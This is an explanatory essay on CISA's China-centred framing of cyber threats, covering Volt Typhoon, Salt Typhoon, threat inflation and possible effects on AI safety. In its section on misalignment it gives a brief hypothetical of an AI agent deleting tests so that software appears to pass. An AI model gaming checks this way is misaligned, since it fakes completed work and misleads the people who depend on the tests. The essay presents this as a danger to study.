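# China-threat framing in US civilian cyber defense and what it means for AI safety

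## The agency, the two hacking campaigns and the questions to ask

China-threat framing in US cyber defense means describing weaknesses in computer networks mainly by naming the Chinese state hackers who might exploit them. The US civilian cyber agency has used this framing in much of what it tells the public since 2023. The framing matters for AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because the agency has begun to issue warnings about AI too, and because rivalry between the United States and China could push AI developers to hurry. The Chinese intrusions are real, but the effects of describing a security problem by its attacker are still unclear, especially the effects on how people think about AI dangers that have no attacker.

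### What CISA does

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress formed it in November 2018 out of an existing directorate and set out its duties in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* section. CISA helps secure the federal government's information systems and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, pipelines, water systems, hospitals and telephone networks that a country cannot do without. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and CISA gives them technical help "upon request", so it works largely by warning and persuading. Easterly (2024), then the agency's director, reported in *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* that nearly 7,000 organizations used its service for finding weak points in their internet-facing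 systems, and that nearly 30 had joined a program through which CISA monitors their networks for intruders. The agency's chief counsel once described it to an audience of lawyers as "non-regulatory, non-law enforcement, non-intelligence", according to Password Protected's *CISA Can Help Your Business* (2019). The label "non-regulatory" no longer fits so well, because by September 2026 CISA was finalizing a regulation on the reporting of cyber incidents, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

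The other two labels separate CISA from the agencies that most often sign its warnings. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into foreign networks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes and arrests people. When hackers get into a water utility, the FBI pursues them, while CISA helps the utility find them on its network and shut them out. US policy has recently turned toward offense, but this division remains. *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 President Trump announced that federal law enforcement agencies could work with private firms on offensive cyber strikes. CISA is not a law enforcement agency. It does work closely with the other agencies, and the law lets staff of the NSA, the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency work inside CISA as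 analysts. Goldstein (2022) told Congress that CISA's joint planning body brings private companies together with the FBI, the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. CISA, the NSA and the FBI also publish joint advisories, which are public warnings with technical advice. The same advisory may contain CISA's instructions for repairing a network and an attribution, which is a public statement of who carried out the intrusion.

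### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Much of the agency's attention to China concerns two hacking campaigns. The Washington Times (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies link one group, which the computer industry calls Volt Typhoon, to the Chinese military, and that the group has operated inside US and other networks since at least mid-2021. CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published a joint advisory about the group's methods in May 2023. In January 2024, Easterly told a House committee that the group was pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to critical infrastructure so that China could disrupt it during a conflict.

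Salt Typhoon is a separate group, also tied to the Chinese state, that broke into the networks of large American telephone and internet companies. The public learned of it in autumn 2024. Its known purpose is espionage, including collecting call records, whereas officials fear sabotage from Volt Typhoon.

### From naming a threat to racing against it

A threat framing describes a problem mainly by who threatens us, which shapes what remedies seem natural. For example, if a water utility has left the factory password on the computer controlling its pumps, an engineer may describe the problem as a bad password, while an official may describe it as the Chinese military being able to control the pumps. Both descriptions can be true, but the engineer's suggests changing the password, while the official's also makes sanctions, retaliation or a ban on Chinese equipment seem natural.

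Securitization, a term from the scholars known as the Copenhagen School, is a stronger move. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone in authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, and the audience accepts that the danger justifies exceptional measures, including ones that break the normal rules. It would be securitization if a government took over a private telephone company without the usual legislation and the public went along because it believed sabotage was imminent. A CISA bulletin urging utilities to change their passwords would not be securitization, whatever country it named. The danger may or may not be real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people.

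In 1998 Buzan and his co-authors saw no need to treat cyber security as a separate field, because they thought alarm about hacking did not affect other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) that this judgment was out of date. They cited a presidential commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, the prominent place of cyber security in the new Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003 and a NATO-backed cyber defense center in Estonia in 2008. They also described "technification", in which speakers present an issue as one for technical experts, so that the experts' recommendations appear politically neutral. Technification fits CISA better than the image of emergency powers does. CISA's authority comes from being right about routers and passwords, and readers may extend some of that trust to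 an accusation against a foreign state when it appears in the same document.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied this kind of analysis to AI. They coded 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and distinguished threat-based language, which points to an adversary and calls for urgent or exceptional action, from risk-based language, which points to conditions that could cause harm and calls for prevention and regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the president and Congress, refers to China 696 times. Passages about militarization make up 10.67 percent of its coded material, and passages about regulation make up 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounts for 1.60 percent and regulation for 20.32 percent. The two texts come from different kinds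 of institution and from different presidencies, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells leave that question open.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells worry that threat-based language can feed race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster and take less care because each fears that the other will get ahead. For example, a company that planned six weeks of safety tests for a new AI model might cut them to two after hearing that a Chinese competitor is about to release its own, even though neither company wanted less testing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the same pressure to make governments less cautious and international agreements harder to reach.

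### Danger without an attacker

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent asked to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests. No intruder is involved, so better protection against break-ins would not help. Hansen and Nissenbaum recall that computer security specialists in the 1990s already used the term "cyberspace safety" for dangers that arise from the unpredictability of computer systems rather than from hostile intent. A threat framing fits such dangers poorly because it starts with identifying an enemy.

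That poor fit leads to the fear of crowding out, where attention or support given to one risk reduces what another receives. A congressional committee with time for one AI hearing a month might spend a whole year on the theft of American models by foreign spies and never examine how the models behave. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn in general terms that securitization can concentrate resources and attention in one direction. Whether it has done so at the expense of work on misalignment is an empirical question.

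### Four premises

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that CISA's warnings about China could make AI less safe. It has four premises:

1. The agency's message centers on China.
2. Such a message feeds rivalry even when the agency has no offensive powers.
3. Officials will apply the same message to AI.
4. The message will then displace concern about misalignment.

The argument needs all four, and each could fail while the others hold.

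A count of CISA's advisories, speeches and campaigns by the attacker they name would largely settle whether China is at the center. Its leaders' stated priorities are also evidence. Nick Andersen, now the acting director, summed up his aim for the staff in 2025 as "what are we doing to deter the threat of China 2027", in an interview excerpted in Security Boulevard's *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond* (2025). The year refers to Western intelligence assessments of when China's military will be ready to invade Taiwan. Advocates outside the agency talk the same way. FDD (2026), a brief for the agency from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls CISA the "first line of defense" against Chinese plans to disrupt infrastructure. Frequent warnings about other attackers, or about none in particular, would count against the premise. Some such warnings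 exist, and testimony by Montgomery (2026) cites one from April 2026, in which the FBI and other federal agencies warned about Iranian attacks on industrial control systems. Easterly's testimony is entirely about China, but that may reflect her audience, a House committee set up to deal with competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

The claim about rivalry is harder to test because it concerns how other people react. It would gain support if Chinese officials used CISA's warnings to justify their own cyber forces, a pattern international relations scholars call a security dilemma, or if American politicians used the warnings to argue for building AI faster. It would lose support if Beijing ignored the warnings, or if their main result was better-defended networks, which don't threaten other countries. Some steps taken against a rival also protect everyone else. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells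 give the example of a rule that makes AI companies guard their most advanced models against Chinese theft, which would also keep those models from terrorists. A change of vocabulary inside CISA is weaker evidence. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency gave its staff guidance in terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. But the wording of staff guidance shows little about how anyone abroad sees the agency.

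CISA put its name to two documents on AI in the autumn of 2026, and these can be used to test whether the message carries over to AI. The premise is stronger if they locate the danger in Chinese companies and hackers and propose the remedies familiar from the typhoon campaigns, and weaker if they describe faults in AI systems themselves. There are reasons to expect either. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that executive departments tend to use the language of risk and defense bodies the language of threat, and CISA sits in a civilian department but often publishes with the NSA. CISA may also have little to say about AI. Its four-year strategy of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

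The claim that China-threat framing displaces concern about misalignment needs the most evidence, because it is causal. The best support would be an experiment in which people randomly assigned to read about the Chinese threat ended up less worried about misalignment than people who did not read about it. Failing that, one could look for hearings, money or staff that moved from misalignment to China. If concern about both rose together, or if fear of China won votes for safety rules, that would cast doubt on the claim. Neglect of misalignment alone proves little, because CISA could overlook it for reasons that have nothing to do with China. CISA has lost about 30 percent of its people since January 2025, a loss that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Cybersecurity Dive would "hurt in every area". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump nominates Palantir security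 chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* that by November 2026 the agency had also gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director.

### Four questions for an official document

Two of the premises, the one about CISA's message and the one about its extension to AI, depend on what official documents contain. The same four questions, put to each document, make the answers comparable:

1. Who is named as the source of harm?
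2. What harm is feared?
3. Who is asked to do what?
4. Would the advice stand if the country's name were removed?

Easterly's testimony shows how the questions work. She named the Chinese state and Volt Typhoon, and she feared attacks that would hamper the US military in Asia or cause "societal chaos" at home. She wanted infrastructure owners to find and evict the intruders, manufacturers to sell products with fewer flaws, and Congress to provide authority and money. Almost all of the technical advice would still apply without the word "China", since a product with fewer flaws is also harder for a criminal gang to break into.

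Andersen's foreword to the October 2026 strategy, quoted by Starks (2026) in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, differs in whom it blames. He blamed "Nation-state actors and other malicious adversaries", a phrase that contains no country name to remove. He described intrusions that interrupt critical operations, and in a comment released with the strategy he called on every company in the infrastructure community to act. News coverage can still bring China back in, however. When CISA launched CI Fortify in May 2026, Andersen spoke of threat actors who seek to disrupt infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. The Washington Times, covering the program that same week, told its readers about Volt Typhoon and a possible invasion of Taiwan.

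The question about removing the name is an imperfect test, because advice can depend on the attacker for sound technical reasons. Volt Typhoon, for example, hides by using tools already on a network, and defenders who know this search differently. A company that expects sabotage in wartime may also need manual controls and spare equipment that a company worried only about theft does not. Passing the test also does not prove that the name had no effect, since a reader may remember China but not the instructions about routers.

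## Volt Typhoon and the warning of sabotage in wartime

The attacker's identity matters more to CISA's advice on Volt Typhoon than to its advice on any other campaign. Officials concluded that the group wanted to be able to shut down infrastructure during a war, and a utility has to prepare differently for a shutdown than for a theft. Whether the China framing is justified here depends on how well the evidence supports that conclusion and how far officials went beyond it in public.

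### The disclosures of 2023 and 2024

On May 24, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into infrastructure organizations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The victims included communications companies, utilities, shipping and transportation businesses, government bodies and educational organizations. Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, has a major US military presence (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It also said that the group usually spies, and it thought the hackers intended to spy in this campaign too.

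CISA's joint advisory of the same day, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, was mostly a technical guide to finding the intruders, and its summary did not mention sabotage.

In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malicious software from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. The hackers had joined these routers into a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one controller, and sent their traffic through it to hide that it came from China. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models so old that the manufacturers no longer issued security updates for them. The operation stayed secret until January 31, 2024, when the Justice Department announced it in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Restarting a router undid the FBI's protections and left it open to reinfection.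 The department urged owners to replace the old routers.

A week later, in their strongest public claim, the American agencies stated "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure. The claim appeared in a joint advisory of February 7, 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water, on the mainland and in outlying places including Guam. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. Some victims were small, weakly defended organizations that served larger ones or important locations. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the warning, although the Canadians judged that the direct threat to their own infrastructure was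 probably lower.

### Hiding among a network's own tools

According to CISA and its partners, a typical break-in starts at an internet-facing device, such as a firewall with an unrepaired flaw. The hackers get in through the flaw and look for an administrator's login. In one case they probably entered through an unpatched Fortinet firewall and took over an administrator's account that someone had improperly stored on it. With such an account they can reach the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's password, and copy its database of scrambled passwords. The hackers probably unscramble them on their own computers, where the victim cannot see the attempts, and can then sign in as if they were employees.

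Much security software looks for programs that intruders bring in, but Volt Typhoon rarely runs any once it is inside a network. Its hackers type commands into tools that come with Windows, such as PowerShell, which administrators use for routine work. Security specialists call this "living off the land". Computers on their default settings record few of these commands, and the hackers delete some of those records. The agencies suspected that in some cases the hackers avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so they wouldn't set off an alarm.

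Detecting this method takes judgment. In the May 2023 advisory, CISA and its partners listed commands that the group had used, but warned that many of them also appear in legitimate work. A utility that finds one has to know what its own administrators normally do before it can tell whether it has an intruder. It also needs old records, preferably on a separate server where an intruder can't erase them, and a small water company may have neither the records nor the knowledge of what is normal.

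### Why officials inferred sabotage

The agencies based their conclusion on what the hackers did after they got in. Spies usually copy documents, but Volt Typhoon's hackers copied passwords, stopped their activity, and returned to the same organizations over several years to check that their logins still worked. They probably took the password database from three servers at one victim over four years. Security companies also reported that the hackers explored networks without taking data out. Easterly added in her written testimony that, according to the intelligence community, the hackers had chosen some victims for potential disruption rather than intelligence value.

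Volt Typhoon's hackers also moved toward operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power switches. CISA and its partners saw them try manufacturers' default passwords on some of these systems. In one confirmed case, the hackers reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second. The agencies warned that such access could let the hackers tamper with server room cooling or disrupt energy and water controls.

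This is good evidence that the hackers wanted lasting access to places where they could do damage. It is weaker evidence about whether China would ever use that access to do so. Some of the access, such as a foothold in a telephone company in Guam, could plausibly serve both spying in peacetime and sabotage in war. The agencies had more evidence than Microsoft had in 2023, because their own teams had worked inside the victims' networks, but nobody had observed any sabotage. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, acknowledged in January 2024 that Chinese code had not yet disrupted any American network. Beijing publicly denies the campaign, though Chinese officials reportedly came close to admitting it in private.

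### Easterly before the House committee

Easterly's written testimony for the hearing of January 31, 2024 mentioned a conflict in Asia but not Taiwan. At the hearing, Mike Gallagher, the committee's chairman, asked her whether China wanted to hold the United States hostage in a crisis or cause casualties inside the country, and she answered "Absolutely". She reminded the committee of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast for several days and kept people from getting to work. Then she asked it to imagine many pipelines failing together, telephones going dead, polluted water making people sick, trains derailing and air traffic control breaking down, which she called "an everything, everywhere, all at once scenario". She said the Chinese government believes such an attack would probably crush Americans' will to defend Taiwan.

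The one real event in the scenario was the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had nothing to do with China. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The attack supports Easterly's point that a failed pipeline frightens people, but it also shows that a pipeline company needs protection whether or not China invades Taiwan.

Much of the rest of her testimony was about American companies. She told the committee that Chinese hackers had exploited "very basic flaws" and that "We've made it easy on them." She said software developers had put new features and speed ahead of security because for decades they had faced no legal liability for defective products. CISA's Secure by Design program was already urging manufacturers to make their products more secure voluntarily. Easterly now asked for a liability law with a measurable standard of care and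 legal protection for developers who met it. This proposal is not in her written testimony.

The answers to the four questions are similar for her spoken testimony and the following week's advisory, except where she went beyond technical defense.

| | Easterly's spoken testimony | February 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | The Chinese state and Volt Typhoon, helped by American software makers | Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom the title already names |
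| Harm feared | Many services failing at once, and a panic that keeps the United States from defending Taiwan | Disruption of infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict |
| Who should do what | Infrastructure companies should report intrusions, use CISA's free services and practice working through an outage; manufacturers should sell safer products | Network administrators should install updates, strengthen logins, keep central records, plan to retire old equipment and search for intruders |
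| Without the country's name | Nearly everything stands except the threat of punishment | The main protective steps stand; parts of the search depend on this group's habits |

When CISA released the advisory, it said the accompanying guidance on living off the land applies "regardless of threat actor" (CISA, 2024). A fact sheet for executives on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting center, likewise recommends defenses against Volt Typhoon "and other malicious cyber activity". Easterly's liability proposal is also useful whether or not the attacker is China, since safer software keeps out criminals too.

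Punishment is the exception. Easterly told Gallagher that preventing the Taiwan scenario would take both strong defenses and a "credible threat". CISA cannot carry out such a threat, and the advice to make one only makes sense if there is an adversary to threaten.

Other speakers at the hearing used stronger language. Gallagher compared the intrusions to bombs on bridges, water treatment plants and power plants, and said that their "sole purpose" was destruction. Krishnamoorthi told the public that the hackers had come to install malware that would cause damage once activated. But the agencies' advisory a week later described hackers who mostly used stolen passwords and rarely installed malware. Harry Coker Jr., then the White House's National Cyber Director, used more general language at the hearing, describing the government's cybersecurity strategy as "threat-agnostic".

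### The message under a new administration

In January 2025, her last month as director, Easterly repeated the warning in CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*. She called China's cyber program the most serious cyber threat to the nation and said that an invasion or blockade of Taiwan could bring attacks on American transportation, telephones, power and water. She wrote that China was a sophisticated adversary but largely used known defects in products, because those were enough.

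The statement was more explicit about offense than her testimony had been. Easterly, who led a purely defensive agency, wrote on its website that good defenses must go together with "equally aggressive efforts to hold our adversary's critical infrastructure at risk". Holding infrastructure at risk means being able to attack it. The agencies had accused Volt Typhoon of preparing for such attacks, and Easterly was recommending that the United States have a similar ability.

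President Trump took office the same month, and CISA soon began to shrink. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the cuts fell heavily on the agency's regional offices, which lost people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. Easterly had told every infrastructure company to get to know its local CISA team, so these losses reduced the practical help available to companies that followed her advice. By May 2026 the administration had approved 329 new hires, with regional teams among the priorities.

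The warning continued after the January 2025 inauguration. Slides dated February 4, 2025, in Oregon Legislature (2025) records included CISA's advice about Volt Typhoon. Later that year, US and allied agencies issued another joint advisory with Chinese state-sponsored hackers in its title, according to GovCon Exec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks*. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that US and foreign authorities warned in April 2026 that Chinese groups were changing how they used covert networks of hijacked everyday devices.

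On May 5, 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, its largest response to the danger of sabotage. The program asks infrastructure operators to prepare for isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting the computers that run equipment from office networks, suppliers and the internet, while continuing to deliver essential services "for weeks to months". Recovery means keeping backups, documenting how systems work, and practicing how to replace them or run them by hand. The program also asks operators to assume that intruders already have some access to their control networks, to identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases, and to agree on how much service those customers will get. CISA modeled the guidance on advice that the Australian government published in 2025, and has begun to assess individual operators' plans.

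The program assumes that CISA and its partners will not evict every intruder. Easterly had talked about finding and "eradicating" Chinese hackers, but she warned that the known cases were probably only a small share of the total. By 2026 the cybersecurity expert Matthew Hartman thought that eviction should remain the goal but "cannot be the lone strategy", as he said in The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*.

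CISA was ambiguous about which adversary the program was meant to counter. Andersen, the acting director, told The Record that it was "not in response to any particular nation-state actor", and he pointed to suspected Russian attacks on control systems in Poland. Yet the first link on the program's web page led to the 2024 Volt Typhoon advisory. On the same page, CISA wrote that Chinese hackers could use their access to "disrupt and destroy" the technology running the country, as The Washington Times reported. President Trump was due in Beijing the following week and had been playing down his differences with China, which may explain Andersen's caution. Andersen may also simply have meant what he said, since the advice works against Russian saboteurs too.

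Chinese hacking also remained a concern elsewhere in the government. Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that in August 2026 federal authorities seized the tools of a Chinese espionage group that had gone undetected in sensitive networks for more than eight years. CISA's emphasis on China survived the change of administration, at least in its published warnings. But the agency had fewer staff to act on those warnings, and on one occasion its acting director was less ready to say that China was the reason.

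### What Silent Train added

On October 28, 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen reported that Volt Typhoon had been running another covert network, which they named Silent Train, since late 2023. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes how the hackers used the network to hide while they attacked the central systems that companies use to manage their devices and networks. The group relied more heavily on Silent Train after the FBI dismantled the router botnet.

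Silent Train has no fixed set of devices that an agency could seize. According to Kapko, the hackers linked several hijacked devices into a chain, worked through it for about four hours on average, and then took it apart. They could build a new chain from different devices in under two minutes. Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telephone companies, government bodies, defense contractors, universities, and organizations in water, energy and transportation. Its lead researcher cautioned that this was not a full count. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities.

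The findings show that the campaign was still active, and they support CISA's shift from removing intruders to withstanding attacks. They also complicate Easterly's claim that the methods were simple, because the group exploited several flaws that the manufacturers had not yet discovered, as well as known ones. The findings are less decisive about the campaign's purpose. The victims fit preparation for sabotage, but they include defense contractors and universities, which a spy would also target.

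### Fair warning or threat inflation

Critics of American cyber policy have long complained of threat inflation, or raising more alarm than a disinterested look at the evidence would justify. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins compared talk of cyber catastrophe with the case for invading Iraq in 2003, when officials asked the public to trust claims it could not check. They also warned that agencies and contractors stood to gain from the alarm. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), Sean Lawson criticized the catastrophe scenarios themselves, citing the history of blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, in which people seldom panicked and societies proved more resilient than planners had feared.

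The comparison with Iraq fits Volt Typhoon poorly. Microsoft published its own evidence, the agencies published the hackers' commands, and Lumen tracked the group for three years from its own network. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, told the House committee that eleven companies had put their names to the May 2023 advisory. The complaint still has some merit. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, objects that officials spent years calling the intrusions highly sophisticated while offering few details. The public also can't examine the intelligence about China's intentions, which is the basis for calling the intrusions preparation for war.

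Officials and companies also had something to gain from the warnings. FBI Director Christopher Wray told the committee that China's hackers would outnumber his cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if the entire staff worked on China, and he immediately argued against budget cuts. Lumen sells security services. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but several organizations with different interests have checked the main claims and found that they hold up.

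Lawson's criticism applies more closely to the "everything, everywhere" scenario. In February 2024 the agencies described one confirmed case in which the hackers had reached a control system. Trains, telephones, water and air traffic failing together across the country would be a far larger event, and Easterly gave the committee no estimate of how likely it was. Her own example, the Colonial Pipeline attack, caused several days of disruption and some panic before the fuel supply returned. But her claim about morale concerned what the Chinese government believes. If Chinese planners expect Americans to give in, they may order the attack even if Lawson is right that Americans would cope, so the utilities would still need to be ready.

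The first reason to name China is that the attribution is accurate. The warning also gives utilities grounds to prepare for sabotage as well as theft. Criminals who shut down a pipeline generally want to be paid and may restore service once they are, but a military attacker in wartime would want the outage to last and might hit many utilities at once, leaving few outside experts free to help. It therefore makes sense for utilities to plan for weeks of isolation.

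The charge of inflation therefore fits some of the speeches but not the advisories. Gallagher's comparison to bombs and Easterly's description of cascading disasters went well beyond what investigators had found, while the February 2024 advisory stayed close to those findings and stated its level of confidence.

Most of the warning's practical value comes from knowing the attacker's purpose, which other attackers may share. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports that specialists in infrastructure security widely assume other countries' hackers have found the same weaknesses. The week that CISA launched CI Fortify, the security firm Dragos reported that a hacker had used an AI model to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. A water company could follow all of CISA's advice on isolation knowing only that a hostile state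 might try to shut it down in a war. Naming China adds a likely place and time, which matter much more to a power company in Guam than to one in Nebraska.

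## Salt Typhoon and the repair of the telephone networks

One practical argument for naming China is that fear of an adversary gets officials and companies to fix what they would otherwise neglect. The Salt Typhoon campaign is a good test of this argument because the hackers targeted the phones of a future president and vice president, which gave Washington good reason for alarm, and two years have passed in which officials and companies could respond.

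### What the hackers took

The hackers mostly took metadata, the records of who called or texted whom and when. *FBI tells telecom firms to boost network security* (Klepper, 2024) reports that they collected it on a large number of customers. The FBI believed that most of these people were in the Washington area, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*. The hackers also got the audio of phone calls and the content of texts from a much smaller group, many of them in government or politics. They also reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In 2025 the FBI confirmed that the hackers had copied some of the information there, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Chinese intelligence could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

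Ryan Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the hackers broke into at least nine American phone and internet companies. The nine include Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, whose researchers later exposed Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network. Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, estimated that the campaign had affected more than 80 countries, according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (2026).

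All of this was espionage. The information was useful to Chinese intelligence right away, whereas Volt Typhoon's access would be useful mainly in a war. In *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) point out that governments commonly spy on each other for national security and grudgingly accept that others do it too. They recall that in 2015, after China stole the records of millions of federal employees, the US Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* that talk of retaliating for Salt Typhoon makes no sense because the United States gains so much from its own digital spying. Beijing denies the campaign, and its embassy in Washington called the accusation "disinformation".

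How to respond to an intrusion depends partly on its purpose. Lonergan and Poznansky doubt that threats of punishment will stop spying, because the secrets are so valuable and the United States spies too. They recommend removing the hackers, rebuilding weak equipment and improving counterintelligence. They see more room for deterrence against Volt Typhoon, since the sabotage has not happened yet.

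CISA generally distinguished spying from sabotage. The joint advisory it issued with partners in August 2025 had "Global Espionage Systems" in its title. Political appointees were less careful. In December 2024 Mike Waltz, soon to be President Trump's national security adviser, called for offensive action against hackers who steal data, spy, and plant "cyber time bombs" in water systems and power grids. Lonergan and Poznansky report that his predecessor, Jake Sullivan, reasoned similarly. In November 2025 Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, called Salt Typhoon the latest in a long history of foreign cyberattacks "for both espionage and potential sabotage purposes", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025). Carr's statement may be accurate about the whole history,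 but a listener could easily conclude that Salt Typhoon was preparing sabotage.

### A Chinese attack or a failure by the carriers

On December 3, 2024, a senior CISA official told reporters that none of the hackers' methods appeared to be new or highly sophisticated, and that many of the ways they got in matched "existing weaknesses" in the equipment carriers rely on. Other agencies later agreed. The FCC wrote in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses" rather than undisclosed flaws. Machtinger also concluded that "the most basic vulnerabilities" still let intruders in.

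Chinese intelligence broke into the American telephone system, where carriers ran old equipment with known flaws and vendors had sold them products that were hard to keep secure. Treating the event as Chinese espionage points toward sanctions and equipment bans, while treating it as a security failure by carriers and vendors points toward deadlines for repairs and penalties for companies that miss them.

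Congress acted on the first description. According to Martin, it responded to Salt Typhoon by confirming a stalled $3 billion program to replace the remaining Chinese equipment in American networks, although every part of the campaign exploited Western-made equipment. Replacing Chinese equipment may be worthwhile for other reasons. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that House investigators found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. But those routes do not explain how the hackers got into American networks.

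Naming a powerful attacker can also make the victim seem less responsible. Few people would expect a telephone company to defeat a foreign intelligence service, though they might well expect it to change its default passwords. The carriers' trade associations told the FCC that the two Typhoon groups had "unlimited resources" and that private companies could not defend themselves alone. In a single document, the FCC mentioned avoidable weaknesses when it recounted the hack but called the hack "sophisticated" when it argued against requiring basic protections.

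T-Mobile's experience suggests that a carrier could resist these hackers. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity and found the intrusion early. Its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile says the hackers came in through another provider's connection and impersonated a trusted router, but never reached customers' calls or texts. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) cautions that T-Mobile did not publish enough technical detail for outsiders to check this.

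In June 2022, before the hack became public, a report that CISA had commissioned found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. EPIC, a privacy organization, obtained it through a lawsuit and released it in November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim may be too confident, because one of the weaknesses in the report was in SS7, an old signaling system for telephone networks, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7 to get in. One of the officials said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance.

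### Secure by Design

CISA also promoted better security without naming an adversary. Its Secure by Design program, which began in 2023, asks technology manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to deal with flaws. In a voluntary pledge that CISA launched in May 2024, software makers promised to work toward goals such as fewer default passwords and wider use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The program's message is that badly made products expose customers to break-ins by anyone, and that manufacturers have to act.

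CISA used the two messages together. Easterly promoted Secure by Design at the January 2024 House hearing on Chinese hacking and said consumers should ask for products built this way, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA ‘Secure by Design,’ Cyber Hygiene Are Key Amid China Threats*. The technical advice also overlapped. After Salt Typhoon, CISA told carriers to change default passwords, and through Secure by Design it asked manufacturers to stop relying on them. The messages differ mainly in who does the work, since a warning about Chinese hackers usually goes to the equipment's owner, who may have hundreds of devices to fix, while Secure by Design is addressed to the manufacturer, which could have fixed them all before selling them. CISA had no power to compel owners or manufacturers to act.

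### What followed the alarm

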